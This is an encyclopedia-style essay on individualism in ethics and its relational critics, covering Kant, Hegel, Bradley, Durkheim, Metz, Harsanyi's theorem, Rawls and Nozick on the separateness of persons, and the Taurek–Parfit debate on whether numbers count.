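# Individualism in Ethics and Its Relational Critics

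## What individualism means in ethics

Individualism in ethics is a family of views that base morality ultimately on how individuals fare, what they want, or what they have a right to. Families, towns and nations matter because of the people in them. Much modern moral philosophy is individualist in this broad sense. Kant held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means. Utilitarians start from each person's pleasures, pains or preferences, and social contract theorists look for rules that individuals would agree to.

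Critics have disputed this outlook since at least Hegel, in the early nineteenth century. Communitarians, feminist writers on care, and philosophers who draw on African and Confucian traditions argue that people become who they are through their relations with others, and that some duties and goods exist only between people. Defenders usually answer that individualists never denied these claims or had good reason to. The two sides often misunderstand each other because they use "individualism" for several different claims.

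An example helps distinguish the claims. A woman is the last teacher of her town's minority language, and her father needs care every day. An employer abroad offers her a job she wants, but taking it would mean leaving both her father and her pupils. Most people would agree that she has reasons on both sides. The dispute is over how her father and the language count in her decision, and why.

### Five claims under one name

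- Egoism is the view that each person ought, in the end, to pursue only his or her own interest.
- Normative individualism is the view that only individuals and their concerns can in the end justify moral rules, and that we owe the justification to individuals alone.
- Value individualism is the view that whatever is good is good because it is good for some individual.
- Status individualism is the view that a being's moral status, its claim to count in its own right, rests only on its own intrinsic properties and not on its relations.
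- Atomism is the view that a person's identity and capacities do not depend on society.

Egoism is the claim that people most often confuse with other forms of individualism. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper (1945) distinguished the contrast between individualism and collectivism from the contrast between egoism and altruism. A position on one does not settle the other, so four combinations are possible. A social class that looks after itself at everyone else's expense is collectivist and selfish. Popper's example of an altruistic individualist is Dickens, who hated selfishness and cared intensely about particular people, but had little patience with devotion to anonymous groups. Popper accused Plato of recognising only two of the four combinations, so that anyone unwilling to sacrifice himself for the whole looked selfish. Scholars have long disputed Popper's reading of Plato,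 but his distinction does not depend on it.

Most individualist theories are not egoist, because a normative individualist has to answer to everyone an action affects, while an egoist weighs the concerns of others only as far as they bear on his own. A consistent egoist therefore rejects normative individualism. The novelist Ayn Rand, whom *Individualism, Political and Ethical* lists among ethical individualists, did deny that service to a group is a proper moral goal, but Kantians and utilitarians do not. They would tell the teacher that her father's needs matter whether or not she cares about them.

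The legal philosopher Joseph Raz accepts a form of normative individualism about group rights but rejects value individualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes his view that a group holds a right only where its members' interests justify placing someone else under a duty. According to *Joseph Raz as a Political Philosopher*, however, he does not think that things are good because they are good for someone, only that anything good can be good for someone.

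In *The Individualism of Value*, McTaggart (1908) defended an older, weaker thesis with a similar name. He held that only conscious beings and their states have value, while G. E. Moore allowed that other things might. One could agree with McTaggart and still think that some states of mind are good without being good for the person who has them. The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack, in *A Natural Rights Case for Libertarianism*, uses "value individualism" for a different claim, that each person has reason to seek his or her own well-being.

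Status individualism is a claim about why a being counts morally, and it leaves open what else may matter. A status individualist can think that killing a stranger is wrong solely because of what the stranger is like, and that friends have reasons to help each other that nobody else has.

Atomism has few declared supporters. Taylor (1985), in *Atomism*, applied the word to seventeenth-century social contract theories and their successors, which treat society as existing for primarily individual ends, and remarked that almost nobody uses the term except critics of the view. The German legal philosopher Dietmar von der Pfordten (2022), in *Five Elements of Normative Ethics*, bases his theory on normative individualism but readily rejects atomism, because people live in families, neighbourhoods and nations, and no reasonable ethics can deny this.

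Individualism can also be a view about knowledge or about what exists. Koons (2019), in *Individualism vs. Collectivism*, argues that the moral question ultimately depends on whether groups are anything over and above their members. But he also says that the view he finds most common among analytic philosophers, that social facts are real and determined by facts about individuals, is compatible with many political positions. The example of Hobbes shows why these doctrines should be kept separate. He explained society entirely in terms of individuals but, as *Holism and Individualism in History and Social Science* points out, still defended something close to absolute rule.

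Strict individualism combines normative, value and status individualism, so on this view relations and groups have no moral weight of their own. It does not include egoism or atomism. The critics most need to refute this position, because someone who holds only one of its three parts can often accept their point and still hold that part.

### Von der Pfordten's normative individualism

Von der Pfordten's theory has five elements, and each takes the one before it for granted.

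He begins with normative individualism, which he divides into two principles: only individuals can be the final point of reference in a moral justification, and every individual whom an action affects must count. His main argument starts from the purpose of morality, which is to settle conflicts between an agent and the others whom the agent's conduct affects. Such conflicts require separate parties. If both were merely parts of a single collective, its decisions about them would be matters of prudence, and neither would owe the other anything. He adds that we can always ask whether the interests of a company or a family match those of its members, but the reverse question makes no moral sense when an act affects a person who represents nobody else. He also argues that nobody does wrong when the members of a club all agree to dissolve it, two friends drift apart, or Czechoslovakia splits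 in two, apart from any disappointed expectations or unfulfilled duties.

The argument from endings supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. It suggests that a community has no claim to survive against the will of all its members. But their relation may still give them reasons while it lasts, just as friends who may part without wrongdoing owe each other a good deal until they do.

The second element specifies what counts about individuals, which is their aims, desires, needs and strivings. Strivings are purely bodily, such as a plant's turning towards the light, so beings other than humans also count. If a person has a will, it takes priority. If others cannot learn it or rely on it, as when a wine lover is about to drink from a glass he does not know is poisoned, they use the first available of these substitutes: what the person wants more generally, what he wanted before, what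 he would presumably want, and what someone like him would typically want.

The third element is that these concerns can bear on any part of an action, including the agent's character and intentions, the act itself, and its consequences. People mind being harmed, but they also mind someone planning to harm them. Von der Pfordten therefore rejects both the consequentialist's exclusive focus on outcomes and Kant's view that the good will ranks above everything else.

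The fourth element is the need for some method of aggregation, that is, of adding or otherwise combining the interests of different people into one ranking. The fifth is his proposal for the method. The more a concern depends on others or on a community, either for its origin or for its fulfilment, the more it may give way, and the more the community may decide by its common goals. He sorts concerns into three zones:

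| Zone | Examples | How to settle conflicts within it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | life, bodily and mental integrity | equal consideration |
| Relative | choice of profession, speech, religion, help in distress | equality for individual actions, with other principles for exchange and public distribution |
| Social | culture, sport, infrastructure, shared projects | the greatest sum of shared interests |

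The individual zone has absolute priority over the other two, and the relative zone generally comes before the social. He refuses to let the greatest sum decide everything, because utilitarians would then take individuals seriously only at the start of the calculation and might neglect them at the end.

The teacher's choice of work falls in the relative zone and the survival of the language in the social zone, so the town may not require her to stay in her classroom. Her father's claim is harder to place. Help in distress belongs to the relative zone, like her career, but if his life depends on her care, his claim seems to belong to the individual zone and would then outrank her choice of work. The answer depends on how duties to help relate to duties not to harm, which von der Pfordten leaves for later work. Von der Pfordten's priorities also mainly govern what others may impose on her.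 On whether she herself has a reason to stay, he says only that an agent may sometimes give preference to those they are close to.

That allowance is the one clear difference between his theory and strict individualism. He denies that a community has any value apart from its members' acceptance of it, and he thinks a being matters morally because of its own concerns.

### Individualism, relationalism and holism

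Von der Pfordten argues mainly against collectivists, who hold that at least some justifications end with a group. In *An African Theory of Moral Status*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2011) argues that the contrast between individualism and collectivism leaves out a third position. He asks why a being can be wronged at all and sorts the answers into three kinds.

Individualists base a being's moral status on something internal to it, such as reason, a soul, or the capacity for pleasure and pain. Holists hold that groups bear moral status. Metz's example is the "land ethic" of the American conservationist Aldo Leopold, for whom the ecosystem matters in its own right. Relationalists hold that a being's status depends on its interaction with another being, or on its capacity for such interaction. They agree with individualists that a being can matter without belonging to a group, and with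 holists that its intrinsic properties alone are not enough. Metz draws his own relational theory from African thought and bases moral status on the capacity for communal relationship.

Belonging to a group is different from having a relationship. Elephants in Kenya and India belong to the same group, their species, but never interact. A tourist who rides an elephant interacts with it but does not form a group with it. In the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2016), Metz and Sarah Clark Miller extend this distinction to right action. Individualists hold that dutiful action promotes or honours some feature internal to individuals, holists that it develops or protects the group, and relationalists that it realises or prizes a certain kind of relationship. Metz and Miller count egoism as a form of individualism, which is another reason to keep the five senses apart.

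The three views allow different reasons why the teacher might stay. An individualist can cite her father's suffering and her pupils' wish to learn. A relationalist can add that she is his daughter. Only a holist can say that the language community itself has a claim on her, beyond the claims of its members.

Andanda and Düwell, in *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics*, argue that the opposition between individualist Western theories and a relational African one is too sharp. Metz, in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, describes them as inclined to find elements of both in every ethical tradition, and replies that he is open to other ways of doing ethics. A footnote in his own earlier article gives their view some support. There he concedes that Kant might count as a relational thinker, since Kant ties moral status to the capacity to act on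 principles that everyone could share.

A relationalist can also accept part of normative individualism. They can agree with von der Pfordten that people owe duties only to individuals but disagree with him about where those duties come from. Only a holist has to reject his first principle outright.

### Three charges, and two meanings of "undermines"

The critics bring three charges, and each bears on a different one of these claims.

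One objection is that individualists have a false picture of the agent. Metz and Miller describe how writers on care replace the independent, rational chooser of much modern moral philosophy with a "self-in-relation", an agent who is vulnerable, emotional and dependent on others. Taken alone, this is an objection to atomism. A normative individualist can accept it, because how a person came to have her concerns does not settle whether those concerns justify moral rules. The critic needs a further premise to connect the two.

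The charge of missing reasons is more fundamental. The teacher seems to have a reason to look after her father that a stranger, equally able to help, does not have. An individualist can derive this reason from other things, such as his expectations, her promises, or the benefits of a general practice of children caring for their parents. The critic replies that this gets the order of explanation wrong, and that she has the reason because he is her father.

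Individualism may seem to leave out goods that no one can have alone. The legal theorist Denise Réaume, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, calls a good "participatory" when one person's enjoyment of it depends on others enjoying it too. Friendship, team games and shared languages are participatory, but clean air is not, since each of us breathes separately. A participatory good may still be good because it is good for each person, and the interests that justify protecting it may belong only to individuals. In *Group rights and shared interests*, Preda observes that many liberals base the rights of cultural groups on the interests of individuals and direct those rights only against outsiders. On that view, speakers of a shared language might have a right that the state fund a school, but no right that a teacher from their own group stay to run it.

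To refute value individualism, a critic has to go further, as the legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović does when he holds that groups can have value independent of what they contribute to their members' well-being. Raz takes another approach, arguing that if personal autonomy is good in itself, then some of the collective goods that give people a range of choices must be good in themselves too. Von der Pfordten replies that autonomy is good only as far as individuals want it, and that a person may use it to become a hermit and give up everything society offers. But a hermit's ability to do without collective goods shows that those goods lack value only if we already assume that value depends on what individuals accept, which is the point in dispute.

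Critics often say that relations or shared goods "undermine" individualism, which can mean two things. The strong claim is that the theory defeats or contradicts itself, so that those who accept its premises must also accept something it denies. *Why do individuals matter?*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, makes a charge of this kind against the Enlightenment idea of the person. It argues that the idea's two commitments, to the moral importance of the individual human being and to the moral importance of rationality, "can serve only to undermine each other". The weak claim is that the theory is incomplete. What it includes may be sound, but it omits reasons or goods that exist.

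The strong reading is harder to defend because the critic has to argue from premises that individualists already hold. The weak reading needs only a convincing example, and many individualists can accept one by adding the missing reason and keeping the rest of their view. Strict individualists cannot do this, because they claim that relations and groups have no moral weight of their own. If being her father's daughter gives the teacher even a small reason to stay, and neither his needs nor her wishes explain that reason, then strict individualism is false, even if it is consistent.

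## Hegel, Bradley and Durkheim on duty and society

Kant held that a person can test a maxim, the rule on which they propose to act, by asking whether they could at the same time will that everyone act on it. The action is wrong if the maxim would become impossible to follow once everyone adopted it, or if no rational agent could will a world in which everyone followed it. Anyone can apply this test alone, without relying on custom or authority. Hegel replied that the test produces duties only for people who have already taken those duties over from their society, an objection meant to defeat Kant on his own premises.

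### The empty test

Kant gives the example of a man who holds money entrusted to him by someone who has since died and left no record of it. The man's maxim is to increase his wealth by every safe means. Kant says that this maxim could not be a universal law, because if everyone denied the deposits that nobody could prove, nobody would make any. Hegel, in *On the Scientific Ways of Treating Natural Law*, an essay of 1802–03, asked what contradiction there would be in a world without deposits. Such a world might conflict with other things people want, but Kant's test was supposed to work without appealing to what people want. Hegel argued that the test establishes only that property is property if there is any, and that Kant assumes the answer to the question that matters, which is whether there should be property.

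Hegel repeated the objection in the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), with starker examples. He argued that a world without property is no more contradictory than a world without this or that nation or family, or without human beings at all. Theft and murder contradict something only if we already accept that property and life deserve respect. Hegel praised Kant for finding the root of duty in the will's own self-determination, but thought that if ethics stops there, people can justify any wrong. Hermann Andreas Pistorius had already made a similar objection in a 1786 review, arguing that Kant's principle needs a prior conception of the good. Paul Guyer discusses Pistorius in *The Original Empty Formalism Objection* (2021).

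Kantians usually reply that maxims already have content. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, agrees that a world without deposits contains no contradiction. She places the contradiction between that world and the man's own plan, which uses a deposit. She prefers to call it a practical contradiction, in which a maxim defeats its own purpose once everyone adopts it. Someone who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep needs lenders to believe him. If everyone in need made such promises, no lender would believe them, so he cannot consistently will both his plan and its universal adoption.

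This answers the objection about the deposit. The man brings the institution into the test himself, so Kant does not first have to show that property is justified. But the reply works best against people who exploit a practice while others keep its rules, and some practices deserve to be broken. Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, discusses Rosa Parks, who defied the segregation of buses in the American South. A maxim of always sitting at the front would have failed the test, because a bus has only so many front seats. Kantians answer that this misdescribes her maxim, which was to oppose unjust rules by permissible means. That maxim passes, but she has to know that the rule is unjust before she can state the maxim.

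Kant also offers other grounds for duties. As Freyenhagen notes, the *Doctrine of Virtue* derives duties mainly from the principle that we must treat humanity as an end, and from two ends that everyone must adopt, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. Hegelians find these too general to guide anyone, since respect requires different conduct in twelfth-century Japan than in present-day Sweden. Kantians reply that only the application varies. The Kant scholar Karl Ameriks adds that Hegel can condemn ancient slavery only by relying on the abstract respect for persons that he meant to go beyond.

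Freyenhagen judges that the Hegelians narrowly win the argument, because Kantians such as Barbara Herman now accept that people must learn which features of a situation matter morally before they can use the test properly. They learn this from their society, and a bad society may teach it badly. That is a serious problem for Kant's confidence that ordinary reason is enough. It is a smaller problem for normative individualism, which can grant that society shapes how people think, as it can when critics attack atomism.

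### Ethical life

Hegel's alternative is ethical life (*Sittlichkeit*), which consists of a community's laws, customs and institutions, together with its members' habit of treating them as their own. Its three parts are the family, civil society (the sphere of work, exchange and legal protection) and the state. These give duty the content that Kant's test lacked. Hegel writes that it is easy to say what a person must do in an ethical community, namely follow the well-known rules of his own situation. He thinks such duties free a person from the pull of impulse and from reflection about what he ought to do that never ends in action.

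Hegel thinks there are only two ways to understand ethical life. We can start from the ethical order as a whole, or we can proceed "atomistically" from single individuals, which gives us only a collection of people side by side. He says individuals are related to this order as accidents are to a substance, as passing features of something that lasts. In an addition to the text, which his editor took from lecture notes, he says that whether the individual exists makes no difference to the ethical order. This is holism, a stronger claim than that people learn their duties from others, and a normative individualist has to reject it.

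Other passages give more weight to the individual. Hegel calls the right of subjective freedom the pivot of the difference between antiquity and modern times, and he says that individuals have a right to find their own satisfaction within the ethical order. He also allows that better people may withdraw into themselves when the world around them has become hollow, as Socrates did when Athenian democracy was in ruins. So he does not recommend obedience to every society. But someone has to judge when a society has become hollow, and its customs cannot supply the standard. Hegel's own standard is whether its institutions make people free, which many individualists could accept.

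Ethical life also helps less than Hegel suggests when roles conflict. The language teacher from the opening example has definite duties both as a daughter and as a member of a profession. Hegel regarded genuine clashes of duty as exceptional and suspected people of inventing them to feel special. Her conflict is genuine, and the rules of her situation do not tell her which duty comes first.

The British philosopher F. H. Bradley gave this argument its best-known English form a century before MacIntyre, Taylor and Sandel revived much of it in the 1980s.

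### Bradley's "My Station and Its Duties"

"My Station and Its Duties" is the fifth essay in Bradley's *Ethical Studies* (1876), and its argument depends on the earlier ones.

1. The aim of morality is self-realisation, which means becoming a self that hangs together as a whole.
2. Pleasure cannot be that aim, because pleasures come and go one by one and never make up a whole.
3. Duty for duty's sake cannot be the aim either, because a bare form gives nobody anything in particular to do.
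4. The self that each of us has to realise is social, since we owe its content to family, language and nation.
5. A person therefore realises himself by taking up his place in this social whole and willing the work that belongs to it.

For the third step, Bradley takes over Hegel's objection and adds one of his own, that Kant's test rules out too much. He argues that if everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor left to help, so the duty would abolish the poverty it presupposes. Korsgaard, who quotes the passage, replies that Bradley has misstated the maxim. She says the maxim is to help those who need it, which people can still hold in a world where nobody needs help.

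The argument depends most on the fourth step. Bradley asks us to imagine an ordinary Englishman without everything he shares with others because of his birth, upbringing and education. He argues that what is left is not recognisably a person. A child is born into a particular family and people, and learns to think in a language already full of their ideas. The "individual" whom some theorists put before society is an abstraction from this socially formed person.

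The fifth step is supposed to supply what the rival theories lacked. The duties of my station have definite content, because institutions exist and other people already live by them. They also bind me whatever I feel. Bradley compares the community to an organism in which each member has a function, and he thinks that a good person who has absorbed the community's spirit can usually see what to do in a particular case without a theory.

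This is a powerful argument against atomism, but the move from the fourth step to the fifth is weaker. The fact that society formed me does not show that I should fill the place it offers. A slave-owner's son, for example, owes his language, manners and sense of himself to a society built on slavery. Bradley needs the further claim that a person can become a coherent self only by serving the society that formed him. That is often plausible for a parent or a doctor in a decent society, but it fails for the slave-owner's son, who might have to break with his station to become someone worth being.

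Bradley saw the difficulty, and the end of "My Station and Its Duties" qualifies the doctrine its title suggests. He admits that a community may itself be confused or rotten, so doing the work of one's station does not guarantee doing right. Moralities also change over time and contain inconsistencies, so a person has to reflect on them rather than simply adopt them. People who know how other ages and nations have lived can form ideas of goodness that belong to none in particular. The pursuit of truth and beauty may also be a duty, and it is hard to assign to anyone's station. The next essay, "Ideal Morality", therefore treats the duties of one's station as the foundation of the moral life but not the whole of it.

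Suppose that the teacher's town expects daughters, but never sons, to give up their work for ageing parents. If the town's expectations settled the matter, her station would require her to do so. But Bradley admits that a society may be bad, so she can ask whether the expectation is fair. She must judge that for herself, using ideas she learned from other people.

### Durkheim and the shared faith in the individual

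In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim made it his central question what the members of a large industrial society still have in common. Hegel and Bradley had said little about this. Durkheim's term for what they have in common is the *conscience collective*, the body of beliefs and sentiments that average members of a society share. The French *conscience* means both conscience and consciousness, so the phrase can suggest a single great mind, but Durkheim thought these beliefs exist only in the minds of individuals. He did think that they form a system with a life of its own, since they outlast the people who hold them and each generation passes them to the next. Consciousness is shared here only in the loose sense that many people believe and feel the same things. Modern accounts of group minds address the further question of whether an organised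 group could have a mind of its own.

Durkheim distinguished two ways in which a society holds together. Mechanical solidarity rests on the likeness of people in small and simple societies, who do similar work and hold the same beliefs. Because they are so alike, a crime offends everyone's feelings, and the law mainly punishes. Organic solidarity develops where labour is divided and people who do different work depend on one another, as the organs of a body do. Much of the law then restores relations that someone has upset, for example by enforcing contracts or awarding damages. As organic solidarity grows, the shared beliefs and feelings that Durkheim called the *conscience collective* cover less of life and become vaguer.

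One shared belief, respect for the individual, grows stronger in the process. In 1893 Durkheim doubted that it could unite people, because he thought it attached them to themselves instead of to society, but in 1898 he argued that it could.

Durkheim wrote "Individualism and the Intellectuals" during the Dreyfus affair. A court-martial had wrongly convicted Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army captain, of treason, and in January 1898 writers and scholars publicly demanded that the case be reopened. The critic Ferdinand Brunetière accused them of individualism, which he called the great sickness of the time, because they set their private judgement above the army and the courts. Durkheim, himself Jewish and an active supporter of Dreyfus, wrote the essay in reply. Lukes (1969) translated it with a commentary in *Durkheim's 'Individualism and the Intellectuals'*.

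Durkheim begins by distinguishing the egoism of Herbert Spencer and certain economists, who reduce society to production and exchange, from the individualism of Kant, Rousseau and the Declaration of the Rights of Man. He is happy to see the first condemned. In the second, a person is sacred because of the humanity he shares with everyone, whatever his particular qualities. Nobody can honour that humanity only in himself, so this individualism is "the glorification not of the self, but of the individual in general". It also protects people more firmly than utilitarianism does, since a utilitarian may suspend one person's liberties for the benefit of the greatest number.

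Durkheim then argues that society needs this belief. No society can hold together unless its members share some moral convictions. As societies grow and work becomes more specialised, people's lives and ideas diverge until they have little in common except that they are human. Respect for the human person is then the only faith they can all still hold. Just as a religion loses its authority when it tolerates sacrilege, a country weakens its last common bond when it knowingly leaves an innocent man condemned. Brunetière had said that the defenders of Dreyfus were endangering the nation for the sake of one man, and Durkheim replied that they were protecting the nation by defending him.

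Durkheim answers the objection that free thought must end in anarchy by arguing that people can rationally defer to experts on questions that require expertise, as scientists do every day. But he thinks nobody needs special training to know whether a court may condemn a man without hearing his defence.

The argument has two weak points. First, Durkheim gives a general account of social growth but little evidence that modern people share nothing except their humanity. Language and national feeling could also unite them, and Brunetière's side was appealing to the nation with some success. Second, cohesion is a risky basis for rights. If condemning an innocent man united a country, the same reasoning would favour condemning him. Durkheim rejects that conclusion. He holds that no reason of state can excuse an outrage against a person, and that a nation that gave up this principle to survive would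 lose what made its survival worthwhile. But these are moral claims that do not follow from his sociology.

Durkheim's point about origins survives both objections. In a footnote he says that the individual receives from society even the beliefs that make him sacred, and that Kant and Rousseau went wrong by trying to derive them from the isolated individual. One can therefore be an individualist and still hold that society produces individuals. As Lukes observes, this breaks the link many writers have made between liberal morality and the view that we must explain society through individuals.

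A strong common morality can therefore itself be individualist. Critics cannot argue that because morality comes from society, it must put society first. The people of the teacher's town may all have learned from their parents and schools, and firmly believe, that nobody has the right to make her stay. If so, that conviction helps hold the town together.

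## The separateness of persons: the case for individualism

Durkheim thought that utilitarianism gives individuals too little protection. In the 1970s several philosophers developed a similar complaint into the most influential modern argument for individualism. They argued that each of us has a separate life, so one person's gain does not compensate for another person's loss. They were criticising utilitarianism, which many people already considered individualist. The economist John Harsanyi had given the theory its most exact defence.

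### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, asked how a rational and impartial observer would rank states of society. His theorem has three premises.

1. Each individual ranks uncertain prospects, such as a coin toss between two outcomes, consistently enough to satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Numbers called utilities can then represent the ranking, and the individual always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.
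2. The observer ranks prospects for society as a whole with the same consistency.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the observer. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Under Pareto indifference, two prospects that give everyone the same utilities must rank equally, so the observer's utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities. The consistency axioms imply that a fifty-fifty chance of two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs, both for each individual and for the observer, and that other odds give an average weighted by those odds. Only a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant, preserves these averages.

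The three premises do not determine the weights. Harsanyi needed a further postulate to rule out negative weights. The postulate is that if someone prefers one prospect to another and nobody has the opposite preference, the observer also prefers the first. Equal weights also require a way to compare one person's utility with another's, since the axioms do not fix the zero or the unit of each person's scale. Harsanyi thought we could make such comparisons. He described an impartial judgement as the one a person would make with an equal chance of being put in anyone's place and having that individual's tastes.

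Amartya Sen later objected that Harsanyi's theorem has little to do with utilitarianism, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount. Utilitarians add up well-being, but Harsanyi's utilities only represent preferences among risks. Suppose everyone is cautious enough to take 10 units of well-being for certain over a coin toss between 25 and 1. The square root of well-being could represent those preferences, and a sum of square roots favours equality more than a sum of well-being does. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem in a wider framework and argued that at least one of Sen's main objections has an answer.

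The premise about the observer is also open to doubt. If two patients need the same kidney equally badly, an impartial observer is indifferent about which of them gets it. An observer who satisfies the axioms then cannot think it better to toss a coin for the kidney than to give it to one of them outright. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer, and many people agree. Society has to be fair to different people, a concern that doesn't arise when an individual chooses only for himself.

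### One life and many lives

Rawls (1999) argues in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person may reasonably accept a loss now for a greater gain later, and Rawls thinks adding up everyone's satisfactions seems natural because we extend this reasoning to society. Utilitarians have often imagined a sympathetic spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own, arranges them into a single system, and works out how to satisfy it best. Rawls compares this spectator to an entrepreneur deciding how to maximise profit. He objects that the right principle for anything depends on its nature, and human societies consist of distinct persons with separate ends.

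Suppose that we can give two people, Ana and Ben, either 10 units of well-being each, or 25 to Ana and 1 to Ben.

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Worst-off person | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6.32 |
| Unequal split | 25 | 1 | 26 | 1 | 6.00 |

A utilitarian chooses the unequal split, because 26 is more than 20. Someone who follows maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, chooses the equal split. A prioritarian, who adds up benefits but gives more weight to those that go to people who are worse off, also chooses the equal split. One way to do this weighting is to add up the square roots of people's benefits, so that a person's first unit adds 1 to the total and their twenty-fifth adds only about 0.1. Anyone who combines many people's interests into one ranking, including developers who use voting rules to train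 AI systems, must choose among rules like these.

Now suppose that the same numbers apply to the two halves of Ana's own life. She can have 10 in each half, or 1 during years of hard training and 25 afterwards. Choosing the training seems reasonable because the person who goes through the bad years also enjoys the good ones. Ben gets no such compensation, because Ana's 25 units do nothing for him. Some people would hesitate even in Ana's case if the bad years were bad enough, but they would still see a difference between asking her to bear them for herself and asking Ben to bear them for her. This contrast assumes that the boundary between two lives is deep, which Derek Parfit later denied.

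In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) used the separateness of persons to defend individual rights. He argued that sacrificing one person for the good of society uses that person for the benefit of others, because there is no larger being that bears the loss for its own later benefit. He concluded that rights limit what we may do to a person, whatever the total gain. He also imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from each sacrifice than its victims lose, so that if only total utility mattered, everyone ought to be sacrificed to it.

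Rawls and Nozick both start from the separateness of persons, but McKerlie (1988), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, points out that Rawls thinks it supports equality and Nozick thinks it supports rights. If Ana already holds her 25 units rightfully, Nozick would forbid us to take some of them for Ben, while Rawls would probably want institutions that leave Ben better off. McKerlie argues that one of Rawls's arguments from the plurality of persons, even if it succeeded, would only refute utilitarianism, not establish Rawls's own principles. Rawls defends those principles mainly through a contract, asking what people would agree to in a fair initial situation.

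### Should the numbers count?

Rawls and Nozick objected to outweighing one person's large loss with other people's gains. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that the number of people has no moral weight of its own, even when everyone stands to lose the same thing. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people think we should save the five unless there is a special reason not to. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance of survival. He would do the same if there were fifty people in place of the five.

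Taurek asks us to suppose that the drug belongs to David, who would surely do no wrong by taking it himself. If we told David that five deaths would be worse than his own, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for each of the five if they died, and worse for David if he did, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as his. If David may save himself, Taurek argues, someone else who owns the drug may take David's side and save him.

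If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects and Taurek could save either five of them or the other one, he would save the five, because their value to him adds up. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person, and no one suffers several people's combined losses, just as no one gets a migraine when many people each have a minor headache.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) rejected the inference from what David may do to what we may do. David may give priority to his own life because it is his, and a stranger with nothing at stake does not have that reason. Many people would similarly allow someone to save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but would think it wrong for a bystander to save one stranger's arm rather than another's life.

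Parfit also thought that Taurek already understood sums of suffering. Fifty headaches in one life involve more suffering than one headache, and they still do when spread over fifty lives. The sum can be greater without anyone feeling all of it, just as one person's fifty headaches add up even though that person never feels them all at once. Parfit denied that saving the larger number shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

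Cohen (2014) argues in *Don't Count on Taurek* that Taurek's position leads to inconsistent choices. A problem of this kind can arise when a doctor can save David, or Erin, or both Erin and Fay. On Taurek's view, she has no reason to prefer saving Erin, or saving both Erin and Fay, to saving David. Yet she plainly ought to save Erin and Fay rather than Erin alone. If having no reason to prefer either of two options meant that they were equally good, these judgements would conflict. Taurek can avoid the conflict by ranking outcomes only as better or worse for particular people, but then he has to explain, without an overall ranking, why she should save Fay as well. He could say that doing so is better for Fay and worse for nobody.

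Few philosophers who accept the separateness of persons follow Taurek this far. They can agree that nobody suffers five deaths and still hold that each of the five people has a claim to be saved.

### The utilitarian replies

Chappell and Meissner (2023) note in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* that Rawls's charge, read narrowly, undermines only one argument for utilitarianism, which extends one person's prudence to society as if society were one person. Utilitarians need not rely on that argument. Chappell and Meissner also distinguish three broader readings, on which the fault lies in what the theory implies.

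On one reading, the problem is that Ben bears a loss and gets nothing in return. Chappell and Meissner answer that the people who would benefit from a sacrifice are also separate individuals with only one life each, and that only an egoist would demand a veto over every loss. Almost everyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor accepts some uncompensated losses. In the example, Ana loses 15 units without compensation when the unequal split is replaced by the equal one. If lack of compensation were enough to condemn a choice, it would condemn both choices. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, makes a similar point against Rawls, whose principles often demand uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy. Nozick can reply that taking something from a person differs from failing to provide it, but that reply rests on a theory of what each person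 is entitled to, which the separateness of Ana and Ben does not by itself provide.

The charge of fungibility is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, imagines Connie, who has one dose of antivenom and two victims of poisoning. She sees that the total well-being will be the same whichever she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that something is wrong with her attitude but denies that utilitarianism requires it. A utilitarian can hold that each person's welfare is a separate good, worth wanting for that person's sake. On this view, Connie should feel torn, and she should regret the other victim's death whichever one she saves.

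Chappell's account also helps explain how trade-offs within one life differ from trade-offs between lives. He suggests that we may treat our own interests at different times as fungible, as an investor treats money. Someone who pays $5 to earn $10 has nothing to regret. If Ana gives up something now for a larger benefit later, her earlier loss may matter only as part of how her life goes as a whole, whereas a loss to Ben remains regrettable even if justified. This answers the accusation that utilitarians do not value individuals, but it will not satisfy Ben if he objects to getting 1 unit when he could have had 10. Chappell accepts that critics may still think utilitarian verdicts are wrong, but he regards that as a different objection.

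A third group of critics object to aggregation itself. In T. M. Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, and we can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Most of us think we should help Jones, however many viewers there are. Chappell and Meissner discuss Parfit's suggestion that we help him because he is much worse off than the viewers, which would support giving priority to the worse off rather than refusing to add up benefits. But if Jones's pain has any finite weight, enough viewers would still outweigh it. Chappell and Meissner think utilitarians can accept this result because human intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable.

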